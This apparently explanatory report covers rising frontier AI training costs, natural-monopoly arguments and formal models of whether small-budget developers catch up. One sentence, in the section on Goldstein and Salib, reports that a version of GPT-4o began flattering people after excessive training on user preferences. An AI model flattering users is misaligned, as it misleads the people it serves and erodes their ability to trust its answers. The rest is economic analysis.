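# Rising AI Training Costs and the Number of Developers Able to Reach the Frontier

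## What it costs to reach the frontier, and the claim that few can pay

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given date. A small number of companies build them, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and the cost of building the largest models has risen almost every year. But the cost of reaching any fixed level of capability keeps falling, because chips improve and researchers find better methods. If the rising cost at the top decides who can take part, a few firms and perhaps a few states will develop the most capable AI, and everyone else will depend on them. The leaders may hold their advantage for only a few months at a time if the falling cost of catching up matters more. Which trend matters more affects competition in the AI market, governments' ability to supervise developers, and the pressure on developers to race one another.

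### Terms

The frontier is the highest level of general capability that any developer has reached by a given date. A model that was at the frontier in 2023 is far behind it in 2026. A frontier developer is an organisation that trains models at or very near the frontier.

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, and a training run is the computation that sets them. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review on which more than 30 countries and international bodies advised, describes the main steps. In pre-training, the developer feeds the model billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Post-training then refines the model for particular uses. The final run produces the model that the developer releases,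 but the many experiments and failed attempts before it use most of the research computing budget.

Training compute is the total arithmetic done in a training run, which researchers count in floating-point operations, or FLOP. Epoch AI, a nonprofit institute that measures trends in AI, estimates that training Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, took about 5×10^26 FLOP. One Nvidia H100, a standard AI chip, would need about 16,000 years at its top speed to do that much arithmetic.

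Some developers release open-weight models, which publish the weights so that anyone can download and run them. Others keep the weights private and sell access. A fast follower matches frontier capability some months later and at lower cost. It can learn from what the leaders publish or train its own model on the outputs of a stronger one, which is called distillation.

### Four costs that are easy to confuse

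Arguments about whether "AI is getting more expensive" often go wrong because the two sides have different purchases in mind.

Reaching the frontier means building a model as good as today's best. The developer pays for the final training run, the research that made it possible, and staff. To stay at the frontier, it then has to pay again, usually more, because the best models keep improving.

Matching a past frontier, which means building a model as good as the best of a year or two ago, gets cheaper over time. That older level of capability is enough for many purposes, but not all. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a study of how far states can supply their own AI for cyber security, points out that a system at that level is useful but lags behind what an adversary may deploy.

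A customer can use someone else's model without training one, either by paying per query or by downloading open weights and paying for the machines to run them. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, measured the cost of a given level of AI performance on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill, and found that it has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. This is a fall in the cost of using AI, so it is not evidence that more organisations can build frontier models.

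A typical one-gigawatt AI data centre requires $38 billion of capital up front and $0.9 billion a year to operate, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. Developers can avoid that outlay by renting computing power, which lowers the sum a newcomer must raise at the start but leaves it dependent on whoever owns the machines. The Chinese company MiniMax, for instance, does all its research computing on cloud services, according to *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026).

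### The 2024 forecast

*The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) is the standard source for the claim that few can pay. It used a cost model to estimate hardware and energy costs for the largest final training runs, at a time when public figures were scarce. The estimates cover models that ranked among the ten largest by training compute when they came out.

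The hardware estimate needs some explanation, because the headline numbers depend on it. Chips remain useful after a run ends, so Cottier and colleagues charged each run only for the value that the chips lost while it lasted. They assumed that a chip loses about 28% of its value in a year, as better chips come out. Their formula is, in simplified form:

cost of the run ≈ value of one chip at the start × total chip-hours ÷ 8,760 × 0.32

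In the formula, 8,760 is the number of hours in a year and 0.32 is the assumed rate of decline. If a developer buys a chip for $30,000 and trains on it for 100 days, the run's share of the purchase price is about $2,650, or 9%. Economists call this an amortised cost.

*How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?* (2024), the summary published alongside the paper, reports that the amortised cost of the final training run had grown 2.4 times a year since 2016, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.0 to 3.1. The most expensive run with a public estimate was OpenAI's GPT-4, at $40 million. At 2.4 times a year, the cost would multiply by about 28 in the 3.8 years from GPT-4's release in March 2023 to the start of 2027. This is the basis for the forecast that the largest runs would cost more than $1 billion by 2027, and for the conclusion that only the best-funded organisations could then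 pay for them.

The estimated growth rate is fairly robust. When Cottier and colleagues repeated the analysis with cloud rental prices, costs were about twice as high on average but grew at nearly the same rate. The date when training costs reach $1 billion is much less certain. Extrapolating from GPT-4 puts it in late 2027 if costs grow by a factor of 2.0 a year, and in early 2026 if they grow by a factor of 3.1.

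Cottier and colleagues selected models by compute, so their sample might have missed a developer that reached the same capability with much less. Their estimates therefore show how much the biggest spenders spent, which may be well above the minimum a developer needs to spend to reach the frontier.

The other feature, amortisation, has the opposite effect. An amortised cost suits a company that already has chips and will keep using them after the run. A newcomer who buys chips must first find the whole purchase price, and Cottier and colleagues estimate that the hardware for GPT-4 cost $800 million to acquire, twenty times the amortised figure. The $40 million also excludes staff. For four models that they studied closely, researchers and engineers accounted for 29–49% of total development cost, counting their shares in the company.

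The last step of the argument, from $1 billion to "only the best-funded", is a judgement, because Cottier and colleagues did not measure how many organisations could raise that much. They say that raising the money depends on investors believing the models will earn it back.

### What a run costs now

The date in their forecast has arrived, or nearly so, and the forecast looks about right or slightly early. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues put current frontier runs at about $500 million in computing resources alone and expected the next generation to need $1–10 billion. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* tracks the record cost of a training run using Epoch AI's estimates. In July 2026 the record was in the hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times the cost of GPT-4, which implies about $400 million in 2023 prices. The 2.4-fold trend would have put it at about $740 million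 by then. *Sovereign by necessity?*, from August, also gives hundreds of millions for the 2026 generation and cites projections of $1–3 billion per model for late 2027.

These figures are probably too low. Developers of the most advanced models disclose little about how they train them, and Poleg warns that the database covers only a subset of models, so the record may rise as Epoch AI adds estimates. The Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻 (Wallstreetcn) reports a much higher figure in *A closed AI model burns $5 billion and may be outdated in months* (title translated). It cites the view of Jeetu Patel, president of Cisco, which sells network equipment to data centres, that training a frontier model now costs $3–5 billion. The article does not say what the sum includes. If it covers experiments and abandoned models as well as the final run, it may be consistent with the lower estimates.

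Bengio and colleagues also give a faster rate of cost growth than the 2024 paper, at about 3.5 times a year since 2020. The two rates differ mainly because they cover different years. The lower one starts in 2016 and stops with models from 2023, while the higher one starts in 2020 and includes the larger runs since 2023. The higher rate is consistent with trends in compute and chip performance. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the compute in frontier language models has grown 5 times a year since 2020, while the performance that a dollar of AI chips buys has improved 1.49 times a year since 2023. Dividing the first figure by the second gives cost growth of about 3.4 times a year. Better chips have therefore made compute cheaper, but developers have spent the savings, and much more, on larger runs.

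The record cost in Poleg's chart has roughly doubled each year since GPT-4, which is slower than either rate. GPT-4 was the most expensive model of its day, so a line that starts from it will tend to rise less steeply than one fitted through all the large models. Missing estimates for the newest models may account for the rest of the difference. Either way, growth of 3.5 times a year is not a reliable basis for predicting the cost of a run in 2030.

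### What frontier developers spend

Being a frontier developer now costs far more than a single training run. In Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Josh You estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of that year. It spent $433 million in all of 2023. Josh You estimates that Anthropic's compute spending is growing fourfold each year and OpenAI's threefold. OpenAI started from a larger base, and Epoch AI reports that it has committed to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026.

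At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic spends $1 billion every nine or ten days. Many large companies and most rich states could pay that sum at least once, though it sounded prohibitive in 2024. They would struggle to match a full year of spending at that rate.

Part of that bill covers running models for paying customers rather than reaching the frontier. In Epoch AI's breakdown for 2025, which relies on press reports of Anthropic's own projections, $4.1 billion goes to training models, including research, and $2.7 billion to serving them. The training figure is more relevant here and is about eight times what Bengio and colleagues give for a single run. A rival trying to keep pace with Anthropic in 2025 by the same methods would have had to budget billions a year. It might have needed far less if it could copy what Anthropic had learned, but how much less is one of the main points in dispute.

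The group of "best-funded" companies can also change. In November 2025 Anthropic had under $9 billion in annualised revenue, and it announced a $50 billion investment in American computing infrastructure. Epoch AI has since traced nearly $50 billion of debt connected with that build-out, and lenders arranged much of it in early 2026, before Anthropic's revenue surged. So a company that isn't yet rich can pay for frontier development if lenders expect it to become rich. Cottier and colleagues named this condition, and Anthropic met it. Anthropic's success is little evidence of whether a newcomer with no frontier model and few customers could borrow on a similar scale. Because this funding depends on expectations, a loss of confidence among investors could also shrink the field quickly, even if the cost of a run stopped rising.

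### What kinds of evidence could settle it

Cost figures show how much the leading developers spend, but estimating how little a rival could spend and still reach the frontier, or how many rivals there will be, requires other evidence.

Economic theory can identify the conditions under which high fixed costs leave room for only one supplier, or for several, but evidence is needed to tell whether AI meets those conditions. Formal models of catching up address the narrower question of whether small or large developers gain more when better methods let both do more with their budgets. The answer depends on assumptions about how capability responds to compute. Measurements of the cost of reproducing an existing capability test some of those assumptions and are the best evidence on how long a lead lasts.

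Market data can show how many developers are at the frontier today and how much of the world's computing power they control, but not why the number is small or large. A field might be small because of cost, or because of scarce talent, export controls or bad management at the firms that dropped out. Case histories help distinguish these causes. If companies or governments have spent as much as the leaders and still fallen behind, money cannot be the only barrier.

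Chipmaking has a longer record than AI, and over decades the cost of the most advanced factories has risen while the number of firms building them has fallen. This history shows that rising costs can reduce the number of firms in an industry, though a chip factory is much harder to copy than an AI model. Prices, contracts and the findings of competition authorities provide evidence of whether a small group of developers behaves like a cartel or like fierce rivals. Forecasts can estimate how many organisations will be able to afford frontier training in 2030, but they are only as reliable as the growth rates they assume.

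## Economic theory: do high fixed costs make frontier AI a natural monopoly?

A natural monopoly is a market that one firm can supply more cheaply than two or more could. Railways are the standard example, because a second line beside the first costs about as much to build but carries few extra passengers. Several economists and lawyers think that frontier AI has a similar cost structure, and that rising training costs may therefore leave only one or a few developers in the market.

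The argument about natural monopoly starts from the difference between fixed and marginal costs. A fixed cost stays the same however much a firm sells, while a marginal cost is what the firm pays to supply one more unit. Training is a fixed cost because the developer pays for it before serving any customers, and the amount doesn't depend on how many customers follow. Answering queries, which the industry calls inference, has a marginal cost because each query uses chips and electricity.

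### The formal test

Economists call costs subadditive when one firm can produce a given total for less than two firms could by splitting it. If C(Q) is the cost of producing a quantity Q, the condition is:

C(Q1 + Q2) < C(Q1) + C(Q2)

Suppose developing a model costs F and answering each query costs c. One firm answering all Q1 + Q2 queries pays F + c(Q1 + Q2). If two firms split the queries, they pay a total of 2F + c(Q1 + Q2), since each has to develop its own model. The difference is F, so the condition holds whenever F is above zero. If development costs $1 billion and answering the whole market's queries costs $5 billion, one firm spends $6 billion and two firms spend $7 billion. If development costs $10 billion instead, the totals are $15 billion and $25 billion. The condition holds in both cases, but the duplicated spending is a seventh of the two-firm total in the first case and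 two-fifths in the second. Almost any software would also meet the condition, so meeting it is little help in predicting how many firms will survive.

The test also assumes that both firms sell the same product. Jon Schmid, Tobias Sytsma and Anton Shenk of the research institute RAND used a longer list of criteria in *Evaluating Natural Monopoly Conditions in the AI Foundation Model Market* (2024). They looked for similar products, economies of scale (a lower average cost as output grows), economies of scope (savings from making several products together), network effects (a product gains value as more people use it) and sunk costs. They counted computing equipment, training data and research as fixed costs, and treated inference as a less significant variable cost. Inference has since become a large cost, at about two-fifths of Anthropic's projected compute spending for 2025.

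A sunk cost is money that a firm cannot get back if it leaves the market. *Economic Foundations*, a post on the economics blog Knowledge Problem, argues that sunk costs, not fixed costs in general, keep newcomers out, because a firm that can resell its equipment risks little by entering. By this standard, the amount developers spend on chips overstates the barrier. GPT-4's final training run used up only about a twentieth of its hardware's purchase price, and the owner could then keep using the hardware or sell it. But salaries, failed experiments and the run itself are sunk costs, and a model that has fallen behind has little resale value.

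### The case for concentration

The economist Anton Korinek and the technology researcher Jai Vipra have published three versions of the natural monopoly argument. In September 2023, when GPT-4 had a clear lead, *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (Vipra and Korinek, 2023) said that the most capable models "will have a tendency towards natural monopoly". In November 2024, *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) counted 16 developers with models better than the original GPT-4 and described competition among the leaders as fierce. The journal version (Korinek and Vipra, 2025) still names natural monopoly as a possible outcome.

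The case for natural monopoly begins with economies of scale and scope. A developer can spread its training cost over any number of customers, and one model can edit text, plan a holiday, check computer code and give health advice. A firm that has trained a model for one of these uses has already paid most of the cost of the others. It may need to fine-tune the model (train it further on specialised data), but that costs far less than the original training.

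Training data and skilled researchers are also scarce. Korinek and Vipra expected developers to run out of high-quality public text soon, and cite a finding that 79% of American news sites blocked OpenAI's data-collecting software. Google and Meta can train on material from their own platforms, an option newcomers lack. Skilled researchers prefer employers with plenty of computing power and strong colleagues, so an entrant has to pay more to hire them away. These researchers also find ways to use less compute, which adds to the leaders' advantage.

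Law professors Narechania and Sitaraman (2024) reach a similar conclusion in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* and use it to argue for regulation. They point out that even free data needs cleaning and labelling, and that websites have begun to charge for data they used to give away. They also stress that the first successful product collects fresh data from its customers, which improves the product and attracts more customers, who supply more data. Because of these factors and the cost of computing, they expect some fields, perhaps many, to support only one or a few foundation models, the large general-purpose models that other firms adapt.

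Korinek and Vipra call the danger market tipping and compare it to the digital platforms of the early 2000s. Many firms entered those markets and accepted years of losses, until most gave up and the survivors earned monopoly profits. Scale, network effects, data feedback and users' reluctance to switch contributed. Korinek and Vipra consider network effects much weaker in AI, since one ChatGPT user gains little when another person joins. They also say user data is not the main source of improvement. They cite work by the economist Joshua Gans showing that data feedback can even favour the trailing firm if the benefit of extra data shrinks fast enough.

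Frontier AI developers have a feedback loop that online platforms did not, because the developer with the best internal model can use it to build the next one. In 2024 Google said that AI generated more than a quarter of its new code, and AI now writes most of the code at the leading developers. If progress does not get harder too quickly, a small lead could widen even without any help from users.

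Fierce competition and heavy losses are normal in platform markets before one firm comes to dominate, so seeing them in frontier AI today does not rule out a later monopoly.

### How many developers a market can pay for

Korinek and Vipra argue that as frontier models become more expensive to develop, a market of a given size can support fewer developers. But the market is also growing, and they could not tell whether costs or the market would grow faster. The following example uses invented figures to show how the number of developers depends on both.

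Suppose that customers spend R a year on AI in total. Firms keep a share m of their revenue after paying to serve customers but before paying for development. Each firm must spend F a year on research and training to stay at the frontier. The industry then has mR a year to cover development, so:

number of firms that can survive ≈ mR ÷ F

Suppose frontier AI developers together earn $100 billion a year in revenue and keep 50% of it after variable costs, which leaves $50 billion a year to cover fixed costs. If staying at the frontier costs each firm $10 billion a year, five firms can survive, but at $25 billion only two can. If total revenue and each firm's fixed cost both quadruple, the number of firms that can survive does not change.

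The formula probably overestimates how many firms the market can support, because it holds m fixed even though each new rival tends to push prices down. Normal Tech's *Up the Stack*, an analysis of the AI business, describes models as largely undifferentiated and switching costs as low, which makes high margins hard to keep. If price competition cut m to 20%, the same $100 billion would support two firms at $10 billion each instead of five. Strong price competition today is therefore a reason to expect fewer developers later, unless they can fund their research some other way.

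In a standard textbook model where margins fall as firms enter, the number of firms rises only with the square root of market size divided by fixed cost. Drew University's *IO Chapter 14 Skip 14.3*, a set of course notes, gives the formula. If the market quadrupled and fixed cost stayed the same, the number of firms would rise from five to about eleven, whereas the simpler proportional formula gives twenty.

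Investors can fund more firms than customer revenue can support, sometimes for years. The formula describes how many firms remain once investors expect their money back.

### When the cost of staying in rises with the market

So far, firms have had to take F as given. *Sunk costs and market structure* (Sutton, 1991) also considers what happens when they choose it. In Sutton's theory, the effect of market growth on concentration depends on whether sunk costs are exogenous or endogenous. An exogenous sunk cost is set by the technology, like the price of the smallest efficient factory. As the market grows, more firms can cover that cost and concentration falls. An endogenous sunk cost is money that a firm chooses to spend to win customers, for instance on advertising or research. A larger market makes such spending more worthwhile because a better product brings in more revenue, and rivals must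 match it or lose customers. Existing firms then spend more as the market grows, which keeps it from making room for new ones.

*Testing for Endogenous Sunk Costs in the Retail Industry*, a study of Chilean retailing, identifies the main implication of endogenous sunk costs as large markets with only a few large firms, where many other theories predict more firms and less concentration. The entry formula shows why. If competition drives each firm to spend 10% of the whole market's revenue on development, then F = 0.1R and, with m at 50%, the number of firms is 0.5R ÷ 0.1R, or five. Because R cancels out, the market supports five firms whether customers spend $100 billion or $1 trillion a year, but each firm's annual development spending rises from $10 billion to $100 billion.

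Sutton tested the theory on twenty food and drink markets in six countries, combining statistics with histories of each industry. Those markets are quite different from AI. *The Biotechnology Sector* applies the theory to an industry where the sunk cost is research, and warns against reading much into a correlation between research spending and concentration. Firms set their research budgets partly in response to their rivals, so high spending in a concentrated market may not have caused the concentration.

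Frontier AI fits Sutton's theory better than it fits the comparison with railways, because developers, not the technology, determine the size of a training run. They choose it using scaling laws, which are measured relationships between training compute and model performance. Spending at OpenAI and Anthropic is growing threefold or fourfold a year, which looks like the escalation Sutton described. But escalation pays only if enough customers will switch to a somewhat better model, or pay more for it. If most are content with last year's capability, firms have less reason to raise F as the market grows, and a larger market can support more of them.

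### Goldstein and Salib's reply

In *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* (2026), the philosopher Simon Goldstein and the law professor Peter Salib argue that high fixed costs and low marginal costs are not enough to create a natural monopoly. Their example is a factory that makes ping-pong balls. Once it is running at full capacity, a second firm may be able to build another factory more cheaply than the first firm could. The example fits AI less well, because any number of data centres can run copies of the same model. A developer that runs short of capacity needs more chips, but it does not need to train the model again.

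Their stronger argument is that fixed costs matter only in proportion to demand. They estimate that training cost about $100 million for GPT-4 and perhaps $1 billion for GPT-5. ChatGPT has more than 900 million users, inference for them may cost about $5 billion, and OpenAI expected revenue of over $13 billion in 2025. They argue that fixed costs do not shut rivals out of a market where $1 billion up front and $5 billion of marginal cost bring in more than $10 billion.

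The example compares the cost of a single training run with a year's revenue, but F should also include what developers spend each year on research, failed experiments and the next run. Goldstein and Salib partly concede this. In a footnote, they attribute the companies' losses mainly to investment in research, development and growth, and they later say the companies put all their profits and hundreds of billions from investors into research and development.

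Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training and research in 2025. Its annualised revenue was under $9 billion that November, so development took at least 45% of revenue, compared with a tenth or less in the example. The roughly $5 billion left after inference in that example would fund five development programmes at $1 billion each, but only one at Anthropic's level. Fixed costs were therefore not small relative to revenue, but this does not show that AI is a natural monopoly, because revenue has since grown a great deal and the whole market is larger than one company's sales.

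Goldstein and Salib could answer that a rival need not match the leaders' research, because it can reproduce the results later. They give two reasons why catching up is cheap. The first is that the cost of training a model to a given capability halves every eight months, as estimated by researchers at Epoch AI. At that rate, matching a $1 billion model costs $500 million after eight months and $125 million after two years. The second is that performance follows a power law in training compute, so doubling performance takes several orders of magnitude more compute. If doubling takes a thousandfold increase, for example, a model trained with a tenth of the leader's compute still performs about 79% as well.

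Their main example is DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with a reported training cost of just over $5 million. Sitaraman, one of the lawyers they criticise, himself described DeepSeek in *Antimonopoly and Artificial Intelligence* as a small firm that had met or exceeded the American companies' performance with a fraction of their resources.

This is a good argument about the AI market as a whole. As Goldstein and Salib put it, the railways would not have been much of a monopoly if the cost of laying track had halved every eight months. The argument is weaker for the frontier, because a follower six months behind is not there and relies on someone else to pay for reaching it. Followers may even reduce the number of frontier developers. If followers took half of the $100 billion in the entry example, the remaining $50 billion would support only two frontier developers at $10 billion a year each.

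Goldstein and Salib argue that user data matters less now that developers improve models through reinforcement learning. A model attempts problems with checkable answers, such as those in mathematics, and training strengthens whatever produced the correct ones. Progress then depends on engineers who can design good problems and virtual environments, and little on customers' conversations. Too much training on users' preferences can do harm, as OpenAI found when a version of GPT-4o began to flatter people. The disagreement is mostly with Narechania and Sitaraman, because Korinek and Vipra had already treated user data as secondary. Developers must pay for environments and the compute to train in them before the first sale, so reinforcement learning may lower the data barrier while raising F. It also doesn't stop a developer from using its best model to build the next one.

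Goldstein and Salib also doubt that one model can suit everyone. Some people like Claude's manner or its code, others prefer ChatGPT for mathematics, and some will pay for both. If such preferences are strong, margins can stay high enough to support several developers. Normal Tech, however, describes models as largely undifferentiated, which suggests that these preferences are weak.

Finally, they defend a small field of developers instead of denying that there will be one, arguing that some market power is useful. They draw on the idea of Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, who shared the 2025 Nobel Prize in economics, that firms innovate most when they face real competition but can still profit from what they invent. Patents work on the same principle. On this view, roughly four frontier developers, with followers close behind, might be near the ideal number.

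Goldstein and Salib describe a scenario for 2045 in which four AI companies each have revenue of $10 trillion and charge little more than the marginal cost of running their models, leaving each with a profit of 1%, or $100 billion. If that is all that remains after serving customers, it must also pay for research and training. OpenAI has already committed about half that sum to compute for 2026 alone, though part of it goes to serving customers. Goldstein and Salib's ping-pong example has the same problem, because two factories that sell at marginal cost never earn back the cost of building them. For four companies to last in such a market, development spending would have to stop growing, or margins would have to be wider.

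### What the theory leaves open

The result of the entry formula varies widely across plausible inputs. With revenue of $100 billion, a margin between 20% and 50%, and development costs between $10 billion and $25 billion a year, the market supports between zero and five frontier developers.

A change in market concentration doesn't settle the question either. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026), a study of the market for language-model services, measures concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, the sum of the firms' squared percentage market shares, which reaches 10,000 when one firm has the whole market. The index was 4,558 at the start of 2023 and fell by 54% in three years, while the cost of training frontier models rose steeply. Under a simple version of the monopoly argument, concentration should have risen. But the fall could mean that revenue outgrew development costs, that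 followers won customers without reaching the frontier, or that investors were supporting firms that will later fail. Only the first would leave lasting room for more frontier developers.

Telling them apart requires knowing how much each developer spends on research and training in a year, and how much revenue it has left after the cost of serving customers. It also requires knowing how much customers would pay for the best model when one six months older is nearly free. Developers publish little about their budgets and margins, and customers' willingness to pay could change with the next model.

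## Formal models of whether small budgets catch up with large ones

The price customers will pay for the best AI model depends partly on how far ahead of cheaper models it is. Several researchers have modeled mathematically what happens to that lead when better chips and methods let every developer do more with the same budget. They agree that the biggest spenders reach new capabilities first. Whether the lead then shrinks depends on how it is measured and on whether small developers also get the improvements.

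### Falling costs help the leaders as well

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, start with the amount of money, i, that a developer spends on training compute. Chip prices determine how many operations the money buys, and the quality of the developer's methods determines how well the resulting AI model performs:

performance = f_a(f_h(i))

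The function f_h gives the number of operations a budget buys, and f_a gives the performance those operations produce. As both improve over time, a given level of performance costs less, so more developers can reach it. This is called the access effect. For example, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The same improvements also mean that any given budget, including the largest, buys more performance, which is called the performance effect.

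Pilz and colleagues illustrate the two effects with a large investor, a company with a moderate budget and an individual. At first, nobody can build an AI model with some capability X. As efficiency improves, the large investor reaches X first, then the company, and finally the individual. Heim and Pilz point out in *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities* that by the time the company reaches X, the large investor may already have a more advanced capability Y. The falling price of an old capability is therefore not evidence that the leaders have lost their lead.

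The example assumes that each budget stays constant, that everyone gets the same improvements, and that developers can use only what they train themselves. The first two assumptions favour small developers, because AI companies' spending on compute rose thirtyfold between 2013 and 2021 and leaders increasingly keep their methods private. OpenAI described the design and training data of GPT-2 in 2019 but disclosed almost nothing about either for GPT-4 in 2023. The last assumption favours the leaders, since others can pay for access to a leader's model, download it if the weights are open, or steal it.

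Pilz and colleagues expect leaders to lose their advantage when better performance becomes impossible or useless. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, so a huge budget can hardly improve on them. An application that recognises a fixed list of voice commands gains nothing from a model that also knows rarer words. At such a limit, the leader stops improving while the cost of matching it keeps falling, so smaller developers catch up. Rapidly diminishing returns would have a similar effect even without a hard limit.

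A rival that matches the leader's performance may still not win the leader's customers. The leader can build its model into products people already use, or use its early profits to grow to a scale that rivals can't reach. Where the reward comes from beating an opponent, as in financial trading or a lawsuit, a very small advantage can be worth a lot.

Pilz and colleagues do not give their curves numerical slopes, so they can show who arrives first but not how large the gap is or how long it lasts.

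### The "meek models" calculation

*Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) compares two developers that both start with $1,000 to spend on a training run. One keeps its budget at $1,000 and produces what the paper calls a meek model. The other, the leader, raises its spending every year.

Their measure of performance is loss, which shows how badly an AI model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. Lower is better. For loss L and training compute C in FLOP, they use a scaling law from 2022 known as Chinchilla:

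L = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7

No amount of compute removes the 1.7 term, because human writing is never fully predictable. The other term, the excess loss, falls slowly. Ten times as much compute removes about 30% of it, and halving it takes almost 90 times as much.

Gundlach and colleagues then assume three growth rates. A dollar buys 1.4 times as much computation each year. Better methods multiply the value of that computation by 2.8 a year, which corresponds to doubling every eight months. Both developers get these gains, but only the leader also raises its spending, by a factor of 3.57 a year. (Training compute for the largest models had grown fivefold a year, and 5 ÷ 1.4 = 3.57.)

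Effective compute, which counts better methods as if they were extra computation, therefore grows 1.4 × 2.8 = 3.92 times a year for the fixed budget and 3.92 × 3.57 = 14 times a year for the leader. They take $1,000 to buy 10^20 FLOP at the start, which gives an excess loss of 0.85. The 1.7 cancels when one loss is subtracted from the other, so the gap after t years is:

gap = 0.85 × [3.92^(−0.155t) − 14^(−0.155t)]

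Both terms in the brackets equal 1 at the start, so there is no gap. The leader's term falls faster at first, and the gap opens. Before long the leader has little excess loss left to remove, while the follower still has plenty, and the gap begins to close. It peaks when the two terms are falling at the same speed:

ln(3.92) × 3.92^(−0.155t) = ln(14) × 14^(−0.155t)

Solving for t gives:

t = ln(ln 14 ÷ ln 3.92) ÷ (0.155 × ln 3.57) = 0.658 ÷ 0.197 ≈ 3.3 years

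The starting budget does not appear in this formula, so it affects the size of the gap but not when it peaks. The peak comes 3.3 years after a given budget was state of the art. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that $1,000 was state of the art in 2017. For a developer that has spent GPT-4's budget on every new model since March 2023, the gap would have peaked in mid-2026.

Under the same equations, the follower's loss after t years equals the leader's loss after 0.52t years, because ln 3.92 ÷ ln 14 = 0.52.

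| Years since the fixed budget was state of the art | Leader's spending, as a multiple of the fixed budget | Gap in loss | Follower's delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.6 | 0.12 | 6 months |
| 3.3 | 67 | 0.20 (peak) | 1.6 years |
| 10 | 340,000 | 0.09 | 4.8 years |
| 20 | 110 billion | 0.01 | 9.6 years |

For a follower on a fixed budget, the gap in loss shrinks after the fourth year, but the delay never stops growing. A developer almost five years behind is not at the frontier, no matter how small the difference in loss is.

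A fixed budget is an extreme case. If a rival always spends a tenth as much as the leader, it stays about ten and a half months behind, the time the leader needs to multiply its effective compute by ten. Under these assumptions, a much poorer rival can still follow the leader closely as long as its budget grows as fast.

The timing of the peak is sensitive to the scaling law. An older law, from 2020, has an exponent of 0.057 instead of 0.155, so returns diminish more slowly. The formula then gives 9.1 years, which Gundlach and colleagues report as about 10, and the gap for GPT-4's budget would not peak until 2032. Eventual convergence does not depend much on choices like this one, though Gundlach and colleagues say the same of their conclusions in general. The six-year difference matters a great deal to a company deciding whether to risk falling behind.

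A small gap in loss might still be a large gap in usefulness. Gundlach and colleagues translated loss into scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, and found that the gap again opens and then closes. The leader's advantage lasts longer when a task requires several correct answers in a row. They also calculated how much text a perfect observer would need to tell which of two AI models predicts better, with a 5% chance of error. Their formula gives about 13 tokens at the peak of the gap and about 220 after twenty years. An ordinary reader would need far more, but 220 tokens is only a long paragraph, so the two models would still be distinguishable.

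### What their data show

The 2025 paper's best evidence for convergence concerns the price of using AI. Gundlach and colleagues took scores and prices from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. They compared the best model overall with the best one priced between $0.50 and $1 per million tokens. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, the gap in scores closed quickly.

In their equations, small-budget users catch up faster than small-budget developers. They assume that the price of running a model of a given quality falls ninefold a year. A user whose costs fall tenfold can run a model ten times larger, which takes about a hundred times as much compute to train efficiently. Eventually the user can afford the best model available and the gap disappears. Like Roodman's figures, this result concerns the cost of using AI, not of building frontier models.

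The data on training budgets are much weaker. Gundlach and colleagues had no figures for training compute, so they used parameter counts instead, which developers disclose only for open-weight models. Parameter count is a rough guide to compute because developers now train small models on unusually large amounts of data or distil them from bigger ones. The gap between models with seven billion parameters and the best models looked constant or growing, but the researchers call the data inconclusive. In their equations, the gap for models of that size peaks around 2027, so a gap that was still open in 2025 is consistent with the equations, but equally consistent with a gap that never closes.

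Lynch nevertheless told MIT Sloan that "you can't expect the largest models to stay significantly more powerful for long". For training, that prediction is based on the equations. With the numbers used in them, the leader's advantage in loss stays above half its peak for about nine years.

### Measures with and without a ceiling

In 2026 the same three researchers and two colleagues revised the result in *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), showing that whether the two developers converge depends on the performance metric. They call a metric meek if the gap between the developers eventually shrinks to nothing, and mighty if it does not.

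Let P(C) be performance at effective compute C, on a smooth curve that never falls. The follower's effective compute grows by a factor of a each year and the leader's by a larger factor, b. The metric is meek if, for any such a and b greater than 1 and any starting compute C0:

P(b^t × C0) − P(a^t × C0) → 0 as t → ∞

Every metric with a best possible value meets this condition, because both developers keep moving towards that value and the gap between them must shrink to zero. Examples include any test scored from 0 to 100%, and loss, which can't fall below 1.7.

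On a metric without an upper limit, the gap between the leader and a follower closes only if the metric grows more slowly than log log C, the logarithm of the logarithm of compute. The proof assumes that the metric's slope against log log C eventually only rises or only falls. When compute grows exponentially, log C grows linearly, and faster for the leader. The leader's advantage on log log C therefore settles at ln(ln b ÷ ln a), where b and a are the growth factors of the leader's and the follower's compute. With the growth rates from 2025, that is about 0.66. On any metric that grows faster than log log C, such as log C, the advantage increases every year.

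The function log log C grows so slowly that raising C from 10^25 to 10^50 FLOP increases it by only 0.69. Few useful measures without a ceiling would grow more slowly, so in practice it is usually enough to ask whether a measure has a ceiling.

Fogelson and colleagues give the example of two software engineers who use AI to write code. The first checks the work every few hours and wants as much of it as possible to be correct. Accuracy can't exceed 100%, so this engineer will gradually stop noticing the difference between an expensive model and a cheap one. The second wants to hand over the longest task that the AI can finish with a tolerable risk of error. Task length has no obvious limit, so this engineer keeps gaining from larger models.

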